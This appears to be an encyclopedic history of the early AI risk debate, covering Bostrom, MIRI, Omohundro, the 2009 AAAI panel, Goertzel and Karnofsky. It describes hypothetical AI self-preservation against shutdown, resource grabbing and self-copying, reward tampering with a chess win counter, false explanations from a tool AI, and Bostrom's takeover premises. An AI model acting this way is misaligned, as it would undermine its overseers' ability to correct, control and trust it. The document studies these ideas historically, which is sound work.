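# The split between AI researchers and early AI risk advocates in the mid-2010s, and its effect on later debates

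## The two groups and the ideas they argued about

In the mid-2010s a loose group of philosophers, physicists, programmers and donors warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction. Few of them built AI systems. Most people who did thought the warning was premature, and some thought it was silly. Khatchadourian (2015) observed in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the people who saw no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence." By contrast, biologists themselves met in California in 1975 to discuss the hazards of their genetic research.

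The dispute peaked in 2014 and 2015, after Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and people still argue about AI safety in much the same vocabulary. The risk advocates were writers, philosophers, donors and scientists who argued before about 2016 that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They spoke of existential risk, a concept Bostrom introduced in 2002 for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most AI researchers, meaning people who publish on AI or build it, were on the other side. Participants, who had a stake in the outcome, wrote most of the surviving accounts. Journalists wrote many of the others and favoured famous names and sharp quotations over typical opinion.

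### AI research before and after deep learning

In 2010, AI researchers worked in university departments and a few company laboratories. They submitted papers for peer review at conferences such as NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference, and showed progress by scores on shared tests called benchmarks. One of the best known is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which a program has to name what each one shows. Khatchadourian reported that people get about five per cent wrong, and by 2015 Google's network got 4.8 per cent wrong. A warning about machines that did not yet exist had no such score, and reviewers had no obvious way to judge it.

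Older researchers also remembered how earlier promises had failed. In 1955 four scientists proposed to make a significant advance on machine language, abstraction or self-improvement in a single summer at Dartmouth College. Programs that did well in the laboratory then proved useless in everyday situations, and funding and interest collapsed in the first of several "AI winters". Researchers responded by splitting the problem into pieces that were useful alone, such as vision and speech, and many stopped trying to build a whole mind. According to Khatchadourian, this made questions about the consequences of success seem distant and left outsiders free to ask them. The attitude lasted, and David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, wrote on his blog that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. His remark appears in Scott Alexander (2015), *AI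 Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post arguing the advocates' case.

Deep learning changed the mood among researchers after 2012. A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple units, each working on the output of the one before. Nobody writes the rules by hand; training adjusts the connections until the network gives the right answers. Researchers had known about neural networks for decades but had struggled to make them work well until large data sets and cheap video-game processors became available. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon told Khatchadourian that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge. Tomaso Poggio of MIT was more skeptical. In October 2014 he said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network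 that wrote captions for photographs, and Poggio replied that it only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. The advocates now had better evidence that progress could come by surprise, but nobody could tell from a captioning program how long it would take to build a mind.

### The risk advocates

The advocates' oldest institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer from the online futurist scene, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first stated mission, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so the founders first wanted to build such an AI and only later turned to reducing the risk from it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin,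 a futurist and technology millionaire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, co-founded by the astrophysicist Martin Rees, launched in 2013.

Two of the main early donors were the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. In August 2011 Tallinn told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he was concerned that AIs superior to humans might wipe them out, and that he wanted more people to think about the risk. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physics blog post from the next day, expresses the wish for something intelligent to tell him but calls this "not a topic I know very much about".

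Much of the argument took place on websites. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and the forum LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. The two men disagreed about how suddenly AI might overtake people, and MIRI published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that the discussion had largely taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he guessed that its speculative tone had put academics off. Many early advocates also came out of transhumanism, a movement that hoped to overcome ageing and even death through technology, which probably added to academics' reluctance. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject.

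The advocates argued with methods from philosophy and from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Chalmers set out numbered premises: there will be AI at human level, then AI above it, then AI far above it, unless a war or a deliberate ban intervenes. A critic has to say which premise fails. Bostrom often reasoned from expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will one day thrive across the cosmos. By his arithmetic, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. The result depends on the size of the imagined future and on whether anyone can know that an action changes the risk by so tiny an amount, and researchers could not settle either question with a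 benchmark.

The advocates did try to be more rigorous. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses hominid evolution and "unknown unknowns" before a short chapter titled "Three Steps Toward Formality", which starts on page 77 of about 90.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. A network that tells two breeds of corgi apart falls well short of this, however accurate it is, because it can do little else. A human-level system could learn both dog breeds and tax law. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Chalmers suggested that such a system would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

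The advocates' best-known reason for expecting the second soon after the first was the intelligence explosion, a supposed process in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again, at growing speed. The standard statement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), written in 1965 by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The advocates saw meeting that condition as the whole problem, but Chalmers and Alexander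 both quote the passage without it.

Good was arguing for building such a machine, not sounding an alarm. His first sentence reads: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Much of the rest is a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might carry meaning. Still, the idea of an intelligence explosion came from respected scientists. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of the early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) found that Good had described the explosion as early as 1959, and that Turing had said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

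A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AI systems now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four. Yudkowsky made this argument in 1996 and later dropped it. Chalmers, who retells it, grants that physical limits would keep speed from becoming infinite. The argument also fails if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, because every doubling then still takes two years.

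*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises other objections from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. He argued that a dog that thinks faster will still never beat a decent human at chess, that it is unclear how to measure intelligence, and that there is no obvious reason why the human level in particular should be the threshold for runaway improvement. The dog example works against the argument from speed, but not against Good's argument, in which machines design better machines and not just faster ones. Good's reasoning also suggests a reply about the threshold: humans design AI now, so a machine that is better at it than they are can take over the job. The argument leaves open whether one such machine would outdo a whole profession of designers.

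### Instrumental convergence and alignment

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that Steve Omohundro presented at an AGI conference in Memphis, and Bostrom later defended it under its current name. Omohundro (2008) began with a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot and claimed that without special precautions it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave a short argument for the first of these behaviors. A robot plays no chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

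*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture in Memphis, sets out the longer version of the argument. A system that picks whatever actions in the world best serve its goal will lose by its own standards if its preferences are inconsistent. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove such flaws. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without these flaws behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent has a reason to keep its utility function as it is, since a different one would lead it to pursue something else. It also has a reason to protect itself and to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with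 almost any goal.

Omohundro allowed a few odd exceptions. For instance, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its own goals, and let its rivals see it, to make a threat credible. He called the tendencies he described drives because they would appear by default, "unless explicitly counteracted". He recalled that some people at his lectures still stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics does not describe intelligence.

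A calmer objection came later from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so more computing power can never lead it to a plan to stop people from unplugging it. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had assumed a system that chooses among actions in the world. The disagreement is about whether people would build such systems and whether the systems would hold stable goals, and his argument could not establish either. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two allies at MIRI, conceded that the case so far was "primarily philosophical" and set out to model it mathematically.

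Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Early advocates called a related aim "Friendly AI". For example, the chess robot's programmers want it to win games, but they tell it to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. The robot can do that by changing the counter directly, without playing chess.

The advocates' basic worry combined a slightly wrong goal with instrumental convergence. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that human values are hard to pin down, so a system's goal may not match them, and that a capable system will try to keep existing and to acquire resources for whatever goal it has. This argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate people. The Singularity Institute likewise called robot rebellion "the stuff of science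 fiction" and said the danger lay in competition for scarce resources that people need to survive.

### Researchers who shared the worry

The two groups overlapped. Russell had co-written the field's classic textbook, and he sat on the advisory boards of the Cambridge centre and of the Future of Life Institute, a new group with ties to MIT. He told colleagues who thought the danger remote about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Omohundro had been a computer science professor at Illinois. McAllester, who led the long-term group on a panel of the field's main American society, told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99 per cent certain of fifty safe years "feels like hubris to me".

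Shane Legg was building AI himself. He wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Superintelligence* and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts that he spoke candidly about the dangers of AI in a 2011 interview with LessWrong. He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Alexander reports that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of joining.

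In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University, treated an intelligence explosion as an open research question and asked what the term could mean. He thought that a society of simulated agents on ever faster computers would bring an explosion of speed, but not necessarily of intelligence.

Alexander put all five men on a list that he compiled to rebut press reports that "genuine" AI researchers were unworried. The list proves that eminent researchers took the subject seriously, but not how many did. Alexander accepted strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, so the list also includes Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

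Russell believed that AI researchers were more worried in private than in public. In a remark that Alexander quotes, he said, without naming anyone, that senior people who had never voiced concern were privately coming to think the issue needed to be taken "very seriously". They may have kept quiet to protect their reputations. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that his fellow academics avoided the subject because they did not want to be mistaken for crackpots.

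## 2000 to 2013: two communities with little contact

### The Singularity Institute and its audience

For most of its first decade the Singularity Institute published its own work. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent, and analysed how its mind might differ from a human one. The institute published the text without journal or conference review. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at a leading AI journal, said in an early response to the idea that he was "not concerned at all about AI being friendly or not". He thought building anything that people could call reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Yudkowsky thought friendliness was a separate problem that solving intelligence would not solve.

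The institute reached a larger audience through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started at Stanford in 2006. "Singularity" was a loose term for the upheaval expected once machines became more intelligent than people. According to the magazine Reason (2007), about 600 people came to the second Summit. Some prominent AI researchers spoke at the Summits, including the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun, but this did not imply agreement, because the institute regularly invited people who rejected its views.

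In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff about their record. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $250,000 from Thiel over the previous year. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with them but few endorsed their mission. He also said that their publications were in philosophy and of "questionable relevance". The staff answered that they were trying to get into academic journals. One of them had submitted a paper to that year's AGI conference, a meeting for people who wanted to build general intelligence.

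Karnofsky suggested that the institute could also win respect by building something harmless and useful, such as a speech recognition or translation program, if it really understood intelligence better than others did. The staff were reluctant because they wanted a friendly AI to come before an unfriendly one, and publishing knowledge that helped anyone build AGI could work against that. Their reasoning was consistent with their beliefs, but it ruled out the kind of achievement that AI researchers knew how to judge.

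In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute claimed more than 30 research papers and dozens of articles on LessWrong, but few of the papers were in journals. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals, two of them published, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book called *Singularity Hypotheses*. One of the four papers was about selecting human embryos for intelligence. MIRI (2013) wrote that its explanatory papers were useful because thousands of people found them on its website, and "not because many people encounter our work in academic journals or books".

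The advocates' ideas did reach students through Russell's textbook. The edition current in 2012 had about three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion, the science fiction author Vernor Vinge's writings on the singularity, and films about robots that escape control. The panel's task was to respond to concerns about loss of human control and to sort "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. Horvitz thus wanted the profession to examine a worry voiced by people outside it. Some panelists thought non-experts had come to see the matter as urgent, and pointed to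 Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel, which had 25 members. They included Thrun and four researchers who later spoke publicly about AI risk: Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich and McAllester. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was on the panel.

After several months of discussion by email and telephone, panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had held their 1975 meeting on genetic research. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), acknowledged the symbolism of the venue but rejected much of the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium, because a sudden advance had allowed them to modify genetic material. AI had instead shown "relatively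 graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly said they found the pace somewhat disappointing.

McAllester chaired one of the panel's three subgroups, on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to give autonomous systems rules of conduct like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that these radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

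In the same part of the interim report, panelists also supported research that the advocates would have welcomed. They agreed that it would be valuable to find methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, since technical work might show how likely each was.

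A second subgroup dealt with nearer-term problems. It discussed using AI to protect privacy, making systems explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty, and handing control smoothly between people and machines. It also worried about malicious use, such as malware that learns about individuals over a long period and then secretly acts against them. The chairs knew of no such attack but wanted defensive research to begin before one happened. The third subgroup considered ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people might react to machines that seem to show emotions they don't have.

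The panel's skepticism is good evidence of what a group of leading researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence against the advocates' arguments, because Horvitz and Selman reported conclusions and gave few reasons. They named Kurzweil and Asimov but none of the institutes that worked on AI risk, and did not discuss Omohundro's argument about AI drives, published a year earlier. The terms of reference also covered the timing of possible successes, but the chairs gave no dates.

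The panel's chairs described their report as interim and said the final one had not yet appeared. AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report and the slides from a 2009 briefing. A LessWrong reader later emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing why the scientists were comfortable. McAllester did not point him to an explanation. He replied that many people had supported that wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen."

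So the subgroup's chair did not share its reassurance. Horvitz, too, had "mixed feelings", as he told a radio interviewer, although he compared the idea that a virtual receptionist might lead to something that takes over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. In 2015, Selman said that opinion in the field had changed since the panel.

Newspapers gave a different impression of the meeting. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a July 2009 *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Anyone who read only the headline would have thought the panel had raised an alarm.

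### Alexander Kruel's letters

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with no position at the Singularity Institute, emailed questions to AI researchers. He described the project as informal interviews for a community blog. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and how hard it would be to go beyond that level. He also asked whether a system might rewrite itself to become vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, how important it was to study the risks first, and how likely human extinction was.

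Kruel reached 37 experts, among them Legg and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each was asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Twenty gave complete numerical answers to the question about dates, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives their medians:

| Chance that human-level AI exists | Median year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 |
| 50% | 2035 |
| 90% | 2070 |

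Most respondents nevertheless found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer put the probability below one per cent, and Tim Finin wrote ".001". Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, by contrast, was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some around.

The two sets of answers together suggest that the dispute was about more than when human-level AI would arrive. A person could expect it within 25 years and still think it safe. But the sample was small and unusual. AI Impacts classified the 27 participants who had answered in enough detail, and counted ten as AGI researchers. These researchers had chosen to work toward human-level AI and were probably more optimistic about reaching it than their colleagues. Later surveys drew on much larger groups.

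The extinction question was also hard to interpret. Kruel asked for the chance of extinction given "badly done" AI, which he defined as AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. Nobody knew how to prove that such a system was non-dangerous, so the definition covered almost every self-modifying AGI anyone might build. Respondents may have pictured something else. William Uther, for instance, thought it unlikely that machines would run amok as in the *Terminator* films. He expected trouble more like that of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. He found this less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. A LessWrong reader praised the comparison but complained that Uther had missed how badly such an accident could end.

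Other forum members were embarrassed by the letters. One wrote that Kruel did not understand the institute's claims and wrote to researchers "in a style that looks crankish". The critic added that he could hardly imagine a better way to prejudice them than an odd letter full of absurd-sounding claims. Kruel objected that he had asked the forum for feedback before sending anything, and that the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the interviews as useful work for volunteers. He saw no way to ask many researchers about this topic "without sounding a bit wacky". He did change some wording. For example, he dropped the phrase "provably friendly" after a reader pointed out that experts would not know what it meant.

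Some researchers volunteered their views without any letter. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price wrote in the *New York Times* that people should consider the dangers of a singularity. Dechter (2013) replied in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a machine learning group's blog, that he was "not remotely worried", and mentioned the many months of hard work he had put into an AI algorithm. Halevy had reasoned similarly. People who struggled every day to make a program do one thing well found it hard to imagine one that was too good at everything. Their experience was good evidence about current methods but weaker evidence about what later methods might do.

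### Ben Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who knew the advocates well. Ben Goertzel, who had founded the AGI conference series, was trying to build AGI. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008, and he was still one of its advisers. When he blogged about his work in October 2010, followers of the institute filled the comments with pleas for him to fail. One told him that going ahead without being certain of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

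Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that AGI might in the worst case wipe out humanity. He rejected the stronger claim that anybody who built it without a proof of safety would very probably do so. He said he had never found a clear written argument for that claim, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
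- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning a rapid burst of self-improvement that people could not stop.
- Unless designers have proved the system friendly beforehand, a hard takeoff will probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

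Goertzel found the first premise plausible but unproven, and doubted the others. Human values seemed robust to him because they had changed over the centuries and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but expected a gradual approach to it, with a system obviously as intelligent as a very bright person well before any explosion. He had no firm view on what would happen after a takeoff, and expected experiments with early systems to provide the answer.

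A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel* thought Goertzel had the second premise wrong. In the commenter's view, the main difficulty was giving a machine roughly human values in the first place, and later drift mattered less. If so, the long history of human values does not answer the argument, because people start with values that a programmer would have to specify. Goertzel partly anticipated this point. He agreed that nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and took this as a reason to doubt that proofs could ever help, since a proof that a system will pursue a goal is no use if the goal is wrong. A proof about a physical computer would also depend on current physics, which might change.

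Goertzel proposed instead to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers or video game characters, study their ethics along with their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. The plan depends on his rejection of the third premise, because the experiments would be dangerous if an early system could suddenly improve itself out of control. Goertzel also thought that delay had a downside, since AGI might cure diseases, and he joked that people who held it back were "killing my grandma".

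The institute engaged directly with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser and Goertzel began with shared beliefs, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course. These views were typical of the transhumanist circles they both came from.

### Holden Karnofsky and the charity's record

Karnofsky was an outsider to AI. GiveWell (2010) records his view that AI posed enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", although he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. He debated the matter with Tallinn in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011). Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn called Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky was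 still not persuaded.

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique on LessWrong. His first objection was that a powerful AI would still be extremely dangerous even if its makers believed it to be Friendly. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, arguing that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the errors.

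Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. Tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then takes that action instead of displaying it. He thought AGI would probably work as a tool, since most software did, and that a tool could help people test ideas for a safe agent. He complained that Omohundro and the institute had simply assumed that an AI would have goals and act on them.

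His remaining objection was that AI might develop in a way that made little sense of the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals. He put the probability of this above 90 per cent too.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool would need much the same safety work as an agent. For example, if its designers told it to make accurate predictions that the user understands, and people asked it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might predict that the patient will soon die, leading the patient to commit suicide. That answer would satisfy both the request and the designers' instructions. If the designers instead rewarded only good outcomes, the system might give false explanations because they get better results. He added that a lot of software already acts without asking, such as a car's stability control, which brakes individual wheels automatically.

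Muehlhauser objected that even if six teams were careful and built only tools, a seventh might still have an incentive to build an agent. Karnofsky had expected this objection. He argued that a team willing to ignore ordinary caution to gain power would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness, so the answer was security against such teams. Neither side could settle how AGI would work, but Karnofsky had shown that the institute's case relied on an assumption it had barely defended in public.

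The rest of the critique was about the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements, published little per person, and in 2009 had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky especially disliked its belief in its own superior rationality. He wrote that when outsiders rejected its arguments, it seemed to conclude that they reasoned badly, but it should have improved the arguments instead.

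Muehlhauser had conceded much of this after reading a draft. He agreed that the complaints either were correct, especially those about past competence, or had never received a clear written answer. He also admitted that the institute's leaders, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

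Some supporters argued that even a minute chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Critics call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", after a story about a robber who promises a vast reward for a small payment. Both sides rejected it, though outsiders often missed this agreement. The institute's staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that they rejected it, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser held that the probability of a large effect was not tiny. However, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument.

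### The turn to mathematics

The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, moved its rationality training to a new group, and took the name MIRI in January 2013. Muehlhauser (2013) explained in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* that the new name would avoid confusion with Singularity University. It may also have helped with recruitment, since, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

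MIRI now put most of its effort into mathematics. Its staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that one of their main questions was how a system could keep the same goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because it implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that must prove a successor trustworthy before approving it may therefore be unable to approve one that reasons as powerfully as it does. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

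The first workshop, in November 2012, brought together Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. They worked on a related result, Alfred Tarski's proof in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group found what MIRI called a "loophole": a system that assigns probabilities to its sentences, instead of only calling them true or false, can describe its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error. This was a definite result that other people could check, though it did not make any AI safe.

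MIRI chose mathematics partly because its strategic research on AI risk rarely gained academic "traction", which it attributed to the work being speculative and relying on assumptions that other researchers might not share. Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they thought it mattered to society. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of MIRI posting it.

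The change brought the advocates closer to mathematicians and logicians than to machine learning researchers. MIRI's problems concerned idealised systems that reason by proof, while the networks that were beginning to win benchmarks in 2012 learned from examples. Goertzel's proposal to experiment on early systems would have led to more contact with people who built AI. Much of the programme was also still unwritten. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook (Open Philanthropy, *conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

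MIRI also cut back its public outreach. The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were doing more outreach, with university prestige that MIRI admitted it could not match, and Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

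## 2014: the public warnings and the arguments that missed each other

### From a conference hall to the newspapers

Russell raised the subject with other AI researchers before newspapers covered it. On 9 August 2013 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015), he chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in Beijing. The speakers were Thrun; Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI; Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute; and Bryson, who described the event in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013).

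The audience filled the hall on a Friday afternoon, though the speakers had wondered whether people would go sightseeing instead. The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist said that catastrophes destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson answered that "groups are getting bigger". Russell wanted AI researchers to follow the scientists who had worked on biological weapons and later helped get them banned, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun was extremely optimistic. The turnout suggests that researchers found the question interesting, but it doesn't show which side they took.

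The warnings reached a general audience the following spring. On 1 May, *The Independent* ran *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Russell and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014), a version of which had appeared elsewhere in April. Hawking and his colleagues started from the Hollywood film *Transcendence* and wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who learn that a superior alien civilisation will land in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. They said that hardly anyone outside four small nonprofits did serious research on the problem.

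Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. On 2 August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight. Musk was an investor in Vicarious, which planned to build an artificial brain, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

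In early 2015, Bill Gates also expressed concern about AI during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) described this as part of "the A.I. panic of 2015" and said the obsession with superintelligence was getting "bigger, and dumber". Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote that the idea of machines enslaving or destroying humanity was "purely science fiction". Writing for the university, Polhemus (2015) summarised his argument in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. In May, the writer Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers.

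Much of the press coverage was therefore about who had the right to an opinion. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the advocates' side, later turned this point against AI researchers in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), his catalogue of objections to AI risk. He argued that an expert on cement is not automatically an expert on where a building needs emergency exits. That is fair, but it assumes AI safety already had experts with a record of being right. In 2014 nobody had one, so readers had to look at the arguments.

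### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* is a long and cautious book, and most people who quarrelled about it in the newspapers knew only a short version. The central argument has six premises:

1. Machines can reach human-level intelligence, and probably will if research continues.
2. A machine at that level could become superintelligent, perhaps quickly.
3. If this happens quickly enough, the leading project may get so far ahead that its system can determine the future without anyone's consent.
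4. High intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
5. Almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, preserve its goal and acquire resources.
6. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that would be safe in such a system, or how to keep the system reliably under control.

Bostrom concluded that an existential catastrophe could be the default result of an intelligence explosion if people don't solve the control problem first.

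He supported the first premise by pointing to several routes. If programming fails, for instance, people might one day scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. For the second he gave a formula in which the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When the system does most of the design work itself, every improvement also increases optimisation power. Bostrom called the rise to superintelligence a takeoff, which could be fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). The third premise depends heavily on the takeoff's speed, because rivals have time to catch up during a slow one.

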